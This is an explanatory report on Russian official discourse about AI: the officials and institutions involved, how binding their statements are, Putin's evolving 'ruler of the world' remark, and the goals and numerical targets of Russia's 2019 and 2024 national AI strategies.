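# How the Russian state talks about artificial intelligence and power

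## Who speaks for the Russian state about AI?

Russian officials treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a question of state power. In September 2017 President Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and officials have returned to the theme in decrees, yearly speeches and school lessons. Their emphasis has shifted since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, after which Western governments imposed sanctions and many foreign technology firms left Russia. Officials now often warn about dependence on foreign software that its makers could turn off and foreign chatbots that might pass foreign values to Russians, and they say the country has to build its own.

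A small group of people does most of the Russian state's talking about AI, and they use a few terms in ways that outsiders can easily misread.

### The vocabulary

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text itself. Chatbots such as GigaChat, from the bank Sber, and Alice AI, from the technology company Yandex, use this technology. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build many products. Russian officials call this a "fundamental model", which in English can sound like a reference to basic research. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it.

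Sovereign AI means AI that a state's own firms develop, train, run and control, so that no foreign party can switch it off or steer it. Putin gave the official meaning in a November 2025 speech, reported by the trade journal NEI Magazine, when he said that Russia's models "must be trained and fully controlled by Russian specialists at all stages". He set a stricter rule for state governance, security and law enforcement, where he wanted Russia to rely solely on its own technology, according to TASS's *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions* (2025).

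A year later, in RIA Novosti's *Путин призвал добиваться независимости ИИ-технологий в России* (2026), Putin warned against a repeat of the situation in which someone presses a button and everything stops working. He thought it no less dangerous that outsiders might covertly use a program in their own interests. The two fears call for different remedies. Nobody abroad can switch off an open-weight model that a Russian firm has already downloaded, but a foreign developer still chose its training data.

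The official term for that second worry is "value sovereignty", the idea that a state must control which values its citizens absorb, including from AI models. The term is recent, and in December 2024 Putin was still saying "worldview sovereignty", according to the Kremlin's transcript (President of Russia, *AI Journey international conference*, 2024).

The Russian word *bezopasnost* means both "safety" and "security", which makes some Russian statements about AI ambiguous. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), the English version of Russia's 2019 AI strategy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates one of the strategy's principles as "security". That principle covers preventing harmful consequences from AI in general, which an English-speaking researcher would more likely call "safety". The ambiguity remains in RT's *Путин*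 (2026), where the president wants Russia itself to control the *bezopasnost*, quality and behaviour of its foundation models. Readers have to judge from context whether he is concerned about hackers, foreign interference or a model that misbehaves by itself.

### The speakers

Putin is the state's main voice on AI. He signs the decrees, and he usually gives his main speech on the subject at AI Journey, a yearly Moscow conference that Sber runs. Other officials quote him. When his aide Alexey Dyumin explained early in 2026 why Russia needed a new AI commission, he opened with "As the President has said" and repeated Putin's line about value sovereignty, according to the Institute of the Information Society (2026), a Russian research organisation.

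The presidential administration is Putin's own staff, separate from the cabinet. Its leading voice on AI is Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff and former economy minister, who toured the AI Journey exhibition with Putin in 2024 and 2025. He has co-chaired the presidential commission on AI since February 2026. The commission's membership suggests that the Kremlin treats AI as a security matter as well as an economic one. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists Putin's former bodyguard Dyumin, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov and Alexander Bortnikov, who heads the domestic security service, the FSB, alongside the ministers for finance, the economy and digital development.

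The government proper, under Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, carries out the policy. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko holds most of its AI posts. He is the presidential commission's other co-chairman and coordinates an AI Development Center that selects successful applications and spreads them through the economy, according to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025). Since March 2026 he has also headed a government subcommittee. The law firm KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026) describes three tiers, with the presidential commission as a "unified headquarters", Grigorenko's subcommittee as the operational staff below it, and working groups under the regional governors. The subcommittee's tasks include writing the criteria for what counts as a Russian AI model, and a good deal of money depends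 on those criteria. Maksut Shadayev, the minister of digital development, communications and mass media, belongs to both the commission and the subcommittee. His ministry deals with both software and the press.

The Security Council advises the president on threats to the country. Putin chairs it, and its members include the heads of the security services and the main ministers. Sergei Shoigu, a former defence minister, became its secretary in May 2024. Belousov and Bortnikov sit on both the Council and the AI commission, so the security services take part directly in AI policy.

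Sber is Russia's largest bank, and the state owns just over half of it. German Gref, who was Putin's economy minister before he took over the bank in 2007, has turned it into one of the country's two main developers of language models. Gref sells AI to the state, hosts the conference where the president gives his yearly speech on AI, and sits on the commission that coordinates the state's AI policy, a combination that would be unusual in most countries. In December 2024 Putin told the conference that a Sber model was sorting the public's questions for his televised year-end phone-in, and he praised its results.

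Yandex, which runs Russia's dominant search engine, is less closely tied to the state. It is privately owned, and its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024. But Yandex, too, shows its products to Putin at AI Journey, and a former Yandex executive, Tigran Khudaverdyan, belongs to the commission.

State media carry all this to the public. TASS is the state news agency. RIA Novosti belongs to a federal state enterprise, Rossiya Segodnya, the news site Vesti belongs to the state broadcaster VGTRK, and RT depends on state funding. *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта». Главное* (Shilova, 2026), a digest of Putin's latest AI speech, appeared on the website of Izvestia, a newspaper that is formally private. But the site carries a notice that the digital ministry, which helps make AI policy, supports it financially.

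The constitution separates the Russian Orthodox Church from the state, but the two are close in practice. The Church also departs further from the official line on AI than the other speakers do. On 26 November 2026, the day of Putin's speech at AI Journey, Patriarch Kirill told a meeting of the World Russian People's Council, a church-led forum, that AI might come to see people as an unnecessary link in the chain of production. He also said that the fulfilment of the prophecies of the apocalypse seemed closer than ever (Ananyeva, *Патриарх Кирилл*, Vesti, 2026). Kommersant's *Патриарх Кирилл связал приближение апокалипсиса с развитием ИИ* (2026) reports his view that people can keep AI under control only through will and morality, and that only faith in God gives them that chance. Kirill does not make AI policy, and his statements about it are not binding.

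### Decrees, instructions, speeches

Whether a statement binds anyone is the most useful thing to know about it, and a quotation in the news rarely makes this clear.

Federal laws, which parliament passes and the president signs, bind everyone in the country. Presidential decrees do too, provided they do not contradict the constitution or a federal law. For example, Putin's decree of October 2019 approved the national AI strategy to 2030 and ordered the government to amend the state's digital economy programme by 15 December of that year, report to him annually, and set aside money in every budget from 2020 to 2030. Not every part of the strategy imposes obligations. One paragraph makes it a basis for the plans of state corporations and companies in which the state holds shares, including Sber, while another only notes that Russian teams regularly win school mathematics Olympiads.

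Presidential instructions rank lower. They are orders to named officials, normally with a deadline, and do not bind the public. The Kremlin often publishes a list of them some weeks after a big speech or meeting. The government also issues its own directives, such as the one in which Mishustin named the members of Grigorenko's subcommittee. The AI ethics code, which Russian companies and institutions began to sign in October 2021, is voluntary.

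Putin's speeches are not binding, but they are often the first step towards a binding document. Every step is visible in the case of the presidential commission on AI. On 19 November 2025 he called for a national task force on homegrown models (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, Reuters). By early February Dyumin was saying that Putin had given the instruction to create a commission. The decree followed on 26 February 2026, and TASS quotes its text in *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*. Mishustin signed his directive on 6 March, and the regional governors had until 1 June to set up commissions of their own.

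The government has been slower to act on other requests. In the same November speech, Putin asked for a national plan to bring generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) into every industry and region. Seven months later, Grigorenko said the government was still working on one, though he cited nearly 200 targets for AI use across 13 sectors and 20 federal bodies, according to the Institute of the Information Society (2026). He also said the government had drafted a bill on AI and would send it to parliament "in the near future".

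The main dates are these:

| Date | Event | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Putin says that the leader in AI will rule the world | Speech |
| October 2019 | Putin approves the national AI strategy to 2030 | Decree |
| October 2021 | Companies begin to sign the AI ethics code | Voluntary code |
| February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine; sanctions and the exit of foreign firms follow | |
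| February 2024 | Putin approves a revised strategy | Decree |
| November 2025 | Putin speaks of "value sovereignty" at AI Journey | Speech |
| February 2026 | Putin creates the presidential commission on AI | Decree |
| November 2026 | Putin revises his 2017 remark at AI Journey and proposes a strategy to 2036 | Speech |

Putin also promised the 2024 revision in a speech first. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly* reports that he pledged a new strategy at the November 2023 conference, about three months before he signed it. Given that precedent, his latest proposal, to extend the strategy to 2036, will probably become a decree too.

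### Belief, policy or persuasion

Official speech is therefore fairly good evidence of policy, especially when a deadline or a budget line follows. It is much weaker evidence of what Putin or anyone else believes. AI Journey is a company's showcase, and Putin walks round the stands before he speaks. In the 2024 speech he said more than once that colleagues had just told him or briefed him on what he was passing on, and some of it sounds like the sales material of the people he had been talking to. He told the same audience that burglaries in Moscow had fallen almost 35-fold "precisely because of the use of artificial intelligence", but gave no starting year and no reason to rule out other causes.

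Officials' admissions of weakness are more credible than their boasts, because the speaker gains less from them. In November 2026 Putin admitted that at a certain moment Russia's foreign partners "simply left" and put its enterprises in a difficult position, though the admission served his argument for buying Russian. When subordinates repeat a statement, the repetition adds little evidence. Dyumin's use of the president's phrase shows that it had become the official line, but it shows almost nothing about Dyumin's own view.

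The state news agency RIA Novosti split Putin's 2026 speech into single-quotation items and posted them within minutes of each other. The item about the button appeared at 18:29, and *Путин* (2026), about models that pass foreign values to millions of users, followed at 18:48. Each item consists of Putin's words and a few lines about the conference, with no outside comment. The private business outlet RBC, however, reported that evening in the headline of *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) that the president had revised his own earlier claim.

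So there is some room inside Russia to report critically on AI, and the patriarch's remarks show that there is also room for alarm. But frank discussion of military AI is dangerous, because since March 2022 Russians have risked up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces. In January 2023 prosecutors declared Meduza, a Russian news outlet that works from Latvia, an "undesirable organisation", and Russians who take part in its work can face prosecution. Researchers in Russia also have reason to be cautious, since much of the country's AI funding comes from the state or from Sber. If no prominent engineer in Moscow disputes the need for value sovereignty, it is hard to tell from outside whether that reflects agreement or prudence. Outlets in exile have trouble getting information too. Meduza's report on the AI commission, for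 example, relied on the order that the Kremlin had put online.

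## What did Putin mean by "ruler of the world", and what does he say now?

Putin made the remark on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, during a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl. The Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. He returned to the idea in May 2019 and November 2026, changing it both times. Journalists and officials abroad have treated the 2017 sentence as evidence of what Russia wants from AI, often leaving out the remarks that came right after it.

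### The lesson in Yaroslavl

The lesson was part of a careers forum. State employers such as the space corporation Roscosmos, the nuclear corporation Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a research centre, were there to help talented pupils choose their future work, according to RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017). The Kremlin's official English transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), includes Putin's opening remarks. He praised a thousand years of Russian history and urged the children to choose a profession early. He conceded that some countries have far more people than Russia and "much more effective" technology and administration. Russia would need "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty, he said, adding that he was talking about competitors, not enemies. He listed promising fields including space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive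 science, but did not mention AI in these remarks.

That came later, when he was talking with the pupils. According to CNN's report, carried by the local American site GantNews, Putin called AI the future of all mankind and said it brought huge opportunities, but also threats that are hard to foresee. He then said that anyone who became "the leader in this sphere" would be "the ruler of the world". He added that it would be better if no particular "pair of hands" achieved a monopoly. If Russia came to lead, he promised, it would share its technology with the rest of the world, as it was already doing with nuclear technology. The Associated Press (AP) also reported that Putin expected drones to fight future wars, and thought that a side that lost its drones to the enemy's would have no choice but to surrender.

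English translations lose two details of the Russian. "Ruler of the world" is *vlastelin mira*, and *vlastelin* is a grand, bookish word that would be out of place in a government strategy. It appears in the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings*. When Putin then warned of monopoly, he said "this monopoly", as though he had just described one. He seems to have used "leader" to mean a country so far ahead that no other country matters, not just one that ranks first.

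The comparison with nuclear technology is also less generous than it sounds, because Rosatom sells reactors abroad, often with Russian loans and fuel, and its customers depend on it for decades.

### How the sentence travelled

The AP ran its story under the headline "Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world". Further down, both the AP and CNN stories included the monopoly warning and the promise to share. RT's *Whoever leads in AI will rule the world* (2017), written for the Russian state's own English-speaking audience, also put the stark version in its headline. It summarised Putin as telling the children that whoever masters AI *first* will rule the world. The word "first", which is not in CNN's version of the sentence, turned a remark about leadership into one about a race.

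Some outlets put the remark in a military context. *Putin to Russian students*, published by EWDN, an English-language news service that covers Russian technology, mentioned it alongside an open letter from the previous month, in which 117 technology leaders, including Elon Musk, asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The article also cited a Russian defence ministry plan, announced that April, to supply the army with AI-powered robotic units by 2025, but noted that Russia's military robots were still remotely operated. Putin had invited the military connection by talking about drones in the same conversation.

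Musk responded on Twitter on 4 September that he thought competition between states for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war, and he listed China ahead of Russia. That week Gregory Allen, the researcher at an American think tank whom EWDN cited on the robots, used Putin's remark to schoolchildren as an argument for American policy in a CNN opinion piece titled "Putin and Musk are right: Whoever masters AI will run the world".

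The Congressional Research Service, which briefs American lawmakers, quoted Putin's sentence in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, first issued in 2018, as a public announcement of Russia's intent to pursue AI. That is a loose reading, because the sentence does not mention Russia.

Putin's sentence was always weak evidence of an arms race. A race requires states to spend money on winning it, and in 2018 Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on the Russian military, put Russia's yearly domestic investment in AI at roughly 12.5 million dollars. Putin's sentence is easier to quote, but China's government had already provided better evidence of a national bid for leadership in July 2017, when it published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

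In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages governments to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. Their objection applies to Putin's actual words as well as to the headlines, since he did tie leadership in AI to power over everyone else.

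The short version was still circulating in July 2026, when *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented it to readers of the technology site TechRadar as an outlook on "geopolitical dominance". Four months later Putin took back at least part of it.

### What the words of 2017 support

Taken alone, the sentence is a conditional forecast that names no country and sets no date. It is not a very good forecast, because Putin did not explain how leading in a technology would let a country rule others. The closest he came was his remark about drones, which covers only war.

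Putin's remark can be read as a warning because he spoke of unpredictable threats just before it and of an unwelcome monopoly just after. The AP used "warned" for both the remark and the line about monopoly. But people who warn of a danger usually want to limit it, and Putin did not suggest a treaty or any restraint on Russia's own work. The only safeguard he offered was that Russia would share the technology if it became the leader in AI.

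That promise is also the best evidence of ambition, because it treats Russian leadership as a real possibility. But Putin said "if", he had left AI off his list of promising fields earlier in the lesson, and Russia had no national AI strategy for another two years. Reading the speech as a statement of Russian intent fits later policy better than it fits what he said that day.

The occasion explains the remark better than any of this. Putin was addressing clever teenagers at an event where state corporations were looking for recruits, and he had just told them that other countries had better technology. "Ruler of the world" was a way to make computing sound exciting to them. The passage is best read as a recruiting talk that included a real worry that someone else might end up with the monopoly, rather than as the declaration of strategy it became famous for being.

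### From leadership to monopoly

Putin repeated the maxim on 30 May 2019, this time to officials and company heads who were helping to prepare the national AI strategy he signed that October. He was chairing a meeting on AI at School 21, a free programming school that Sber runs in Moscow. He said it was clear to everyone that if someone secured a monopoly in AI, they would become the ruler of the world. He also called for Russia to have technological sovereignty in AI.

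The new condition, monopoly, is much harder to meet than leadership, because a leader can have rivals close behind. It is also easier to believe that a monopolist could dictate terms to other countries. If "this monopoly" in 2017 referred back to leadership, then in 2019 Putin only said more precisely what he had meant the first time. But the new wording leads to a different policy. Only one country can lead, and in 2019 few people expected it to be Russia. Any country with competent models of its own can stop a foreign supplier from having a monopoly over it, so the 2019 wording gave Russia an aim it could reach without leading.

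In November 2023, a year after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, Putin complained at the AI Journey conference that Western search engines and generative models were selective and biased, and that they sometimes ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture. Officials have since built that grievance into a doctrine about values. Putin also called the monopoly and dominance of such foreign products in Russia unacceptable and dangerous.

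When Putin warned of a monopoly in 2019, he was worried about one power controlling AI everywhere. In 2023 he used the word for foreign firms controlling the AI that Russians use, which could happen without anyone ruling the world. His remedy changed too. The revised strategy he promised in 2023 was meant to strengthen Russia's own products through more computing power and more training for specialists. His 2017 remark in Yaroslavl had not suggested that Russia might need to defend its own market.

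### The revision of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, at AI Journey, Putin brought up the old remark himself. He dated it to ten years earlier (it was nine) and recalled saying that a country that achieved leadership in AI would be the ruler of the world. He said the situation had changed radically since then. According to RIA Novosti's sister agency Prime, he said that owning even the newest generation of AI no longer guarantees technological superiority or stable long-term development by itself. To hold leading positions, he said, a country must get people and autonomous systems to work together as harmoniously as possible, and rebuild its management, production, economy and social services around that task.

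| Date | What Putin was talking about | What he said would follow |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Leadership in AI | The leader rules the world |
| May 2019 | A monopoly in AI | The monopolist rules the world |
| November 2023 | Foreign dominance of AI in Russia | An unacceptable danger to Russia |
| November 2026 | Owning the newest AI | No guarantee of superiority or long-term development |

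Putin withdrew only the idea that having the best technology is enough. "By itself" leaves room for the view that a country still needs the newest AI, along with other things, and he explicitly offers his recipe as a way to gain "leading positions". The revision does not affect his 2019 claim, because a country can own the newest models without being the only one that does. His statements could all be true together if "leadership" now means being best at using AI.

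He explains the change by pointing to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. RIA Novosti quotes him as saying that foundation models, which a couple of years ago only responded to users' requests, are becoming the "brain" of agents that plan their work, consult other devices, and check and correct their own mistakes. In Sputnik International's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), a state-media account for foreign readers, he adds that agents are becoming participants in public and business relations and are forming an "agent economy". He wanted AI to spread to every part of the economy and people's lives.

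The argument makes sense, because a chatbot can be useful to a country in which most offices and factories go on as before, but agents do the work itself. The gain from agents therefore depends on how much work employers hand over to them and on whether managers reorganise the rest. Putin connected this to Russia's shortage of workers. According to *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, he said that autonomous systems and agents were already replacing junior staff in many fields and would replace middle-ranking staff in the foreseeable future.

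Not every outlet noticed that Putin had changed his mind. The Russian news site Infox ran a headline, with a misprint in it, saying that the leading country in AI will become the ruler of the world. It reported that Putin gave the old maxim as a new warning and then said he had been saying so for ten years. Infox is almost certainly wrong. Prime published Putin's own words four minutes later, and both Anadolu and RBC describe a revision. Most likely someone at Infox noted that Putin had recalled the old claim but missed the "however" that followed. RBC mixed up two versions of that claim. It summarised the claim as being about a monopoly, which is the 2019 wording, but Putin had recalled the version about leadership.

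State media aimed at foreigners gave Putin's revision little prominence. Sputnik International put the spread of AI in its headline and reported the sentence about superiority without mentioning the 2017 remark it corrected. *Putin revela las claves para liderar el desarrollo de la IA* (Benítez, 2026), for listeners in Latin America, presented the speech as advice on how to lead in AI while keeping one's sovereignty. Someone who knew only the 2017 remark would not have learned from either account that Putin had revised it.

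### A change of view, or an accommodation to Russia's position

Two points suggest that Putin's change of view was a considered one. First, the view he expressed in November can be supported on grounds unrelated to Russia's difficulties. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made a similar argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which holds that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economy, and that being first to invent it mattered less. Second, Putin gave a reason that he could not have given in 2017, because agents of the kind he described did not exist then.

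The timing and the rest of the speech also suggest that Putin was making a case for staying out of a spending contest Russia could not win. Russia's models trail the best American and Chinese ones, so he has an obvious interest in the idea that owning the best is not enough. In Sputnik International's account, he dwells on how expensive the most advanced models have become. He said that giant computing centres are being built and that overcoming the barriers would take huge new investment, yet long-term commercial success is probably not guaranteed and the banks that lend to such projects are taking risks. He was speaking at the headquarters of a bank that builds advanced models.

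His evidence of Russian competence supported the same conclusion. He said that Russian researchers were among the most cited in the world in AI, which is a claim about papers that a speaker makes when he cannot say that his country has the best model.

A week earlier he had sounded more confident. RT reported, in a headline and a single sentence, that Putin said on 19 November, after meeting Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, that Russia had a global advantage in AI. Two other state outlets gave more detail. Prime reported that he meant energy for developing AI, and the Chinese edition of Sputnik, which belongs to the same enterprise as RIA Novosti, mentioned hydrocarbons, hydropower and renewables. The news site Lenta.ru, citing RIA Novosti, reported that he named Russia's lead in civilian nuclear technology. So the advantage was in energy, one of the things AI requires, and it counts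 only if Russia also has the chips to use the electricity.

In Moscow, Anadolu reports, Putin said that electricity shortages and weak grids were making the technological race between countries harder, and he called for more nuclear plants, large and small. Across the two speeches, he shifted the focus of the contest to adoption, where the winner is not yet known, and to energy, where he believes Russia is strong. One would expect a politician to adjust a maxim this way once it had become awkward.

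This conclusion may be correct, even though it is convenient. But adoption is not an easy substitute for invention. According to Ding, the countries that spread a technology best were those that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. Putin cites a shortage of workers as a reason for using AI, but that shortage could also slow its spread, because someone has to install the systems and redesign the work around them.

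Putin's support for Russian-made models is further evidence against the idea that he simply thinks ownership matters less. If he did, the cheapest course would be to download foreign open-weight models and spend the money on using them. Instead, Benítez quotes him as saying that Russia is betting on sovereign foundation models and will keep developing them because they multiply the country's technological, industrial and scientific potential. Sputnik International reports that he wants Russia at the forefront of the technology. He also said that AI could become an even more powerful weapon in human hands, so he has not dropped the military side of his 2017 remark.

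Putin's statements are consistent if the purpose of owning AI has changed. In 2017 he described AI as something that could give one country power over the rest. By 2026 he was describing a Russian model mainly as protection against dependence on foreigners for working software or for values. A model can provide that protection without being the best in the world, as long as it is good enough for Russians to use and Russia controls it.

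## What do Russia's national AI strategies promise?

Russia has one national AI strategy, in two versions. Putin approved the first in Decree 490 of 10 October 2019, a little over four months after he said that a monopolist in AI would rule the world. He revised it heavily in Decree 124 of 15 February 2024. The 2019 version is outward-looking and has almost no numerical targets, while the 2024 version has many and blames "unfriendly" countries for part of Russia's difficulties.

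### The text of 2019

The strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions and, on specific tasks, gets results "at least comparable" to those of human intellectual work, in CSET's translation. The set includes hardware and networks as well as software and data handling. This definition can include a data centre, yet it excludes a program that does its one job slightly worse than a person would. That suits a state that wants to fund a whole industry, but it would not help anyone decide whether a particular product is AI.

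The strategy's stated aims are a better quality of life, national security and public order, and a competitive economy with leading positions in AI worldwide. Although national security is one of the aims, the priority areas are civilian, and the strategy has no section on the armed forces. For the economy, it lists better planning, automated routine work, autonomous equipment, safer workplaces, more loyal customers and better hiring. For social policy, it lists health care, education and public services.

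The October text also describes, in drier language, the monopoly that worried Putin in May 2019. According to one paragraph, a few leading participants in the world market are working to secure their dominance and putting up barriers to everyone else. The next presents the strategy as necessary for Russia to join the "group of world leaders" and therefore to become technologically independent. So in 2019 officials expected Russia to become independent by becoming a leader. They were not yet arguing that Russia needs its own models even if those models are not the best.

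Everyone who carries out the strategy must observe seven principles: human rights (including the right to work), *bezopasnost* (safety or security), transparency, technological sovereignty, close links between research and industry, "reasonable thrift", and competition between Russian organisations. Technological sovereignty means "the necessary level" of self-sufficiency, which Russia would reach partly through the "predominant use" of domestic technology. Both phrases leave room for foreign products, though much less room remains under Putin's 2025 demand that Russian specialists control the country's models at every stage.

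The rest of the 2019 strategy is just as open to the world. It calls for exports, competitive salaries for foreign specialists, Russian participation in international research conferences, and Russian-written open-source software libraries for worldwide use. Its drafters probably did not expect Russia to be cut off from foreign technology within three years.

They were also ambitious about what the Russian original of the decree calls "universal (strong)" AI, meaning a system that can solve varied problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions as a person can. English speakers usually call this artificial general intelligence. The strategy makes creating it a goal of basic research. The research priorities include algorithms modelled on bee swarms and ant hills, systems that teach themselves, and systems that break difficult tasks into parts without help, much as AI agents now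 do. The drafters warned only that creating strong AI might have negative consequences because of the social and technological changes that come with AI. They did not raise the possibility that people might lose control of such a system.

### Deadlines without figures

Under the strategy, Russia was to have microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as any in the world by 2024, as well as high-performance data centres, many more specialists, and the laws the strategy required. By 2030 it was to have data centres running on Russian processors, no shortage of specialists, and universities among the world's best in AI.

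CSET (2019) also criticized the strategy, less than three weeks after Putin signed it. It complained of vague metrics and of "no concrete deadlines, budget, or enforcement mechanisms", and pointed out that the text did not name the head of the government commission that would carry it out. Some of this is too harsh. The strategy does have deadlines, Decree 490 ordered yearly budget allocations, and the drafters left the numerical targets to a later action plan. But the complaint about metrics is fair. One goal for 2024, for example, was "a significant increase" in scientific articles and their citations, which almost any increase would satisfy.

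As checks, the strategy requires a yearly government report to Putin and a revision every three years. The revision is to be based on a joint report by the government and an association of AI companies and research organisations. The same association was to help the government write the action plan and its targets. Sber, Yandex and other large companies founded such an association, the AI Alliance, in November 2019. The firms that the policy supports therefore had a say in both setting its targets and judging the results. The revision due in October 2022 came sixteen months late.

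### What changed in 2024

By then Russia was under Western sanctions and ChatGPT had appeared. TASS reported that Decree 124 made about 40 pages of amendments. One new passage says that "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" and other changes in the market in 2022 and 2023 created new challenges for Russia. Another says that unfair competition by those countries led to a decision to restrict access to AI technologies.

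Werner (2024), in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy*, lists the challenges as a lack of computing power, dependence on imported hardware, a shortage of skilled people, low use of AI in government, legal barriers, poor data and threats to cybersecurity. The 2019 strategy had promised to fix several of these by 2024. Sanctions explain some of the hardware problems, and the departure of foreign firms and many Russian programmers after the invasion explains some of the staff shortage. But Russian lawmakers created the legal barriers inside Russia, and foreign governments did not stop Russian ministries from using AI.

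The order of priorities changed to match. In 2019, support for research was the first of six objectives and hardware was the fourth. In Werner's summary of the revised objectives, access to infrastructure comes first. The government promised to offer researchers, students and start-ups discounted computing, support Russian electronics manufacturers, and give grants to developers. It also promised to require "trusted" AI wherever the technology carries risks.

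ChatGPT's influence is easiest to see in the vocabulary. DataGuidance's *Russia*, a note for lawyers, lists "large generative models", "artificial intelligence model" and "strong artificial intelligence" among the new definitions. It also lists "dataset" as new, although the 2019 text had already defined it.

The 2024 revision mainly dropped vague promises of "significant" increases, replacing them with baselines and figures. The figures also show how far Russian ambitions had shrunk. The 2019 strategy called for Russian AI to win "a significant share of the global market", which was forecast to reach almost 140 billion dollars by 2024. The 2024 revision set a target of 60 billion roubles in yearly Russian sales of AI development and operation services by 2030, or about 656 million dollars at the exchange rate TASS used. That is less than half of one per cent of the earlier market forecast,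 and the world market has grown a great deal since. The two numbers do not cover exactly the same products, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

### The targets for 2030

These are the main targets in the revised strategy, with the pace that each requires over the eight years from 2022:

| What officials count | 2022 | 2030 | Pace required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer capacity | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop | 39% a year |
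| University graduates specialising in AI, per year | 3,000 | 15,500 | 23% a year |
| Sales of AI development and operation services, per year | 12 billion roubles | 60 billion roubles | 22% a year |
| AI's contribution to GDP | 0.2 trillion roubles | 11.2 trillion roubles | 65% a year, or about 43% if the target is a running total |
| Economic sectors ready to introduce AI | 12% | 95% | 10 percentage points a year |
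| Workers with AI skills | 5% | 80% | 9 percentage points a year |
| Citizens' trust in AI | 55% | 80% | 3 percentage points a year |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The American supercomputer Frontier passed that mark in 2022, so the combined target for Russia's supercomputers is roughly what one American machine could do eight years earlier.

The sector target is often misreported. Gateway to Russia's *How AI is developing in Russia*, written for foreign readers, correctly describes it as the share of sectors ready for AI. Azernews, an Azerbaijani outlet, reported it as a target of introducing AI in 95 per cent of organisations. That would be far harder to meet, because a sector can be ready for AI without making much use of it.

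The target for trust in AI differs from the others because the government can meet it either by making AI more trustworthy or by praising AI on television.

### Eleven trillion roubles

Officials quote the target for AI's contribution to GDP more than any other. Putin cited it in November 2025 when he asked for a national plan for generative AI, according to TASS's *Putin orders creation of national plan for implementation of generative AI*. The contribution has to grow 56-fold, from 0.2 trillion roubles in 2022 to 11.2 trillion in 2030, which requires growth of about 65 per cent a year. At that rate, AI would contribute about 1.5 trillion roubles in 2026 and 6.8 trillion in 2029, and would have to add more than 4 trillion in the last year alone.

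This assumes that the target is a yearly amount, but it may be a cumulative total. The office of Dmitry Chernyshenko, the deputy prime minister then in charge of AI policy, described the 11.2 trillion as a total by 2030 and made it conditional on "maximum investments over 5 years", according to *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln due to massive introduction*. If the government adds up each year's contribution, growth of about 43 per cent a year is enough to reach the target, and AI would contribute only some 3.6 trillion roubles in 2030. Prime Minister Mishustin seemed to mean a yearly amount. In TRT World's *Russian PM* (2024), he put the effect in 2030 at more than 10 trillion roubles and said it would add almost 6 per cent to GDP, which is about right for a single year's output. Officials have used the same headline figure for both readings, which differ by a factor of three.

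Progress is equally hard to judge. Before the revision, Chernyshenko forecast that AI would generate about 1 trillion roubles for Russian companies by 2025, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. In February 2024 Mishustin said the economic effect had already reached about 1 trillion roubles. In May Chernyshenko put it at more than 1 trillion, according to TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*.

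The officials' figure of 1 trillion probably measures something other than AI's contribution to GDP. An "economic effect" can include money that a company saves or sales that it wins from a competitor, and neither necessarily adds to GDP. If the figure did measure AI's contribution to GDP, that contribution would have grown fivefold in little more than a year after 2022, when sanctions were making hardware harder to buy. It would also be well ahead of the government's path, since growth of 65 per cent a year would not reach 1 trillion until after 2025. Even if the figure is sound, reaching 11.2 trillion six years later would require growth of about 50 per cent a year.

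### Counting papers

The government can report progress more precisely on research, where it has done well by its own measures. Минобрнауки's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, a short statement from the science ministry, compares the results for 2024 with the plan:

| Measure | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles in top-quartile journals | 90 | 165 |
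| Russia's h-index in AI | 56 | 78 |
| Papers at the leading AI conferences | 90 | 111 |

An h-index of 78 means that 78 Russian papers have at least 78 citations each. Old papers keep gaining citations, so a country's h-index can rise but rarely falls, which makes it an easy target to meet. When researchers publish nearly twice as many articles as planned, the target was probably too low.

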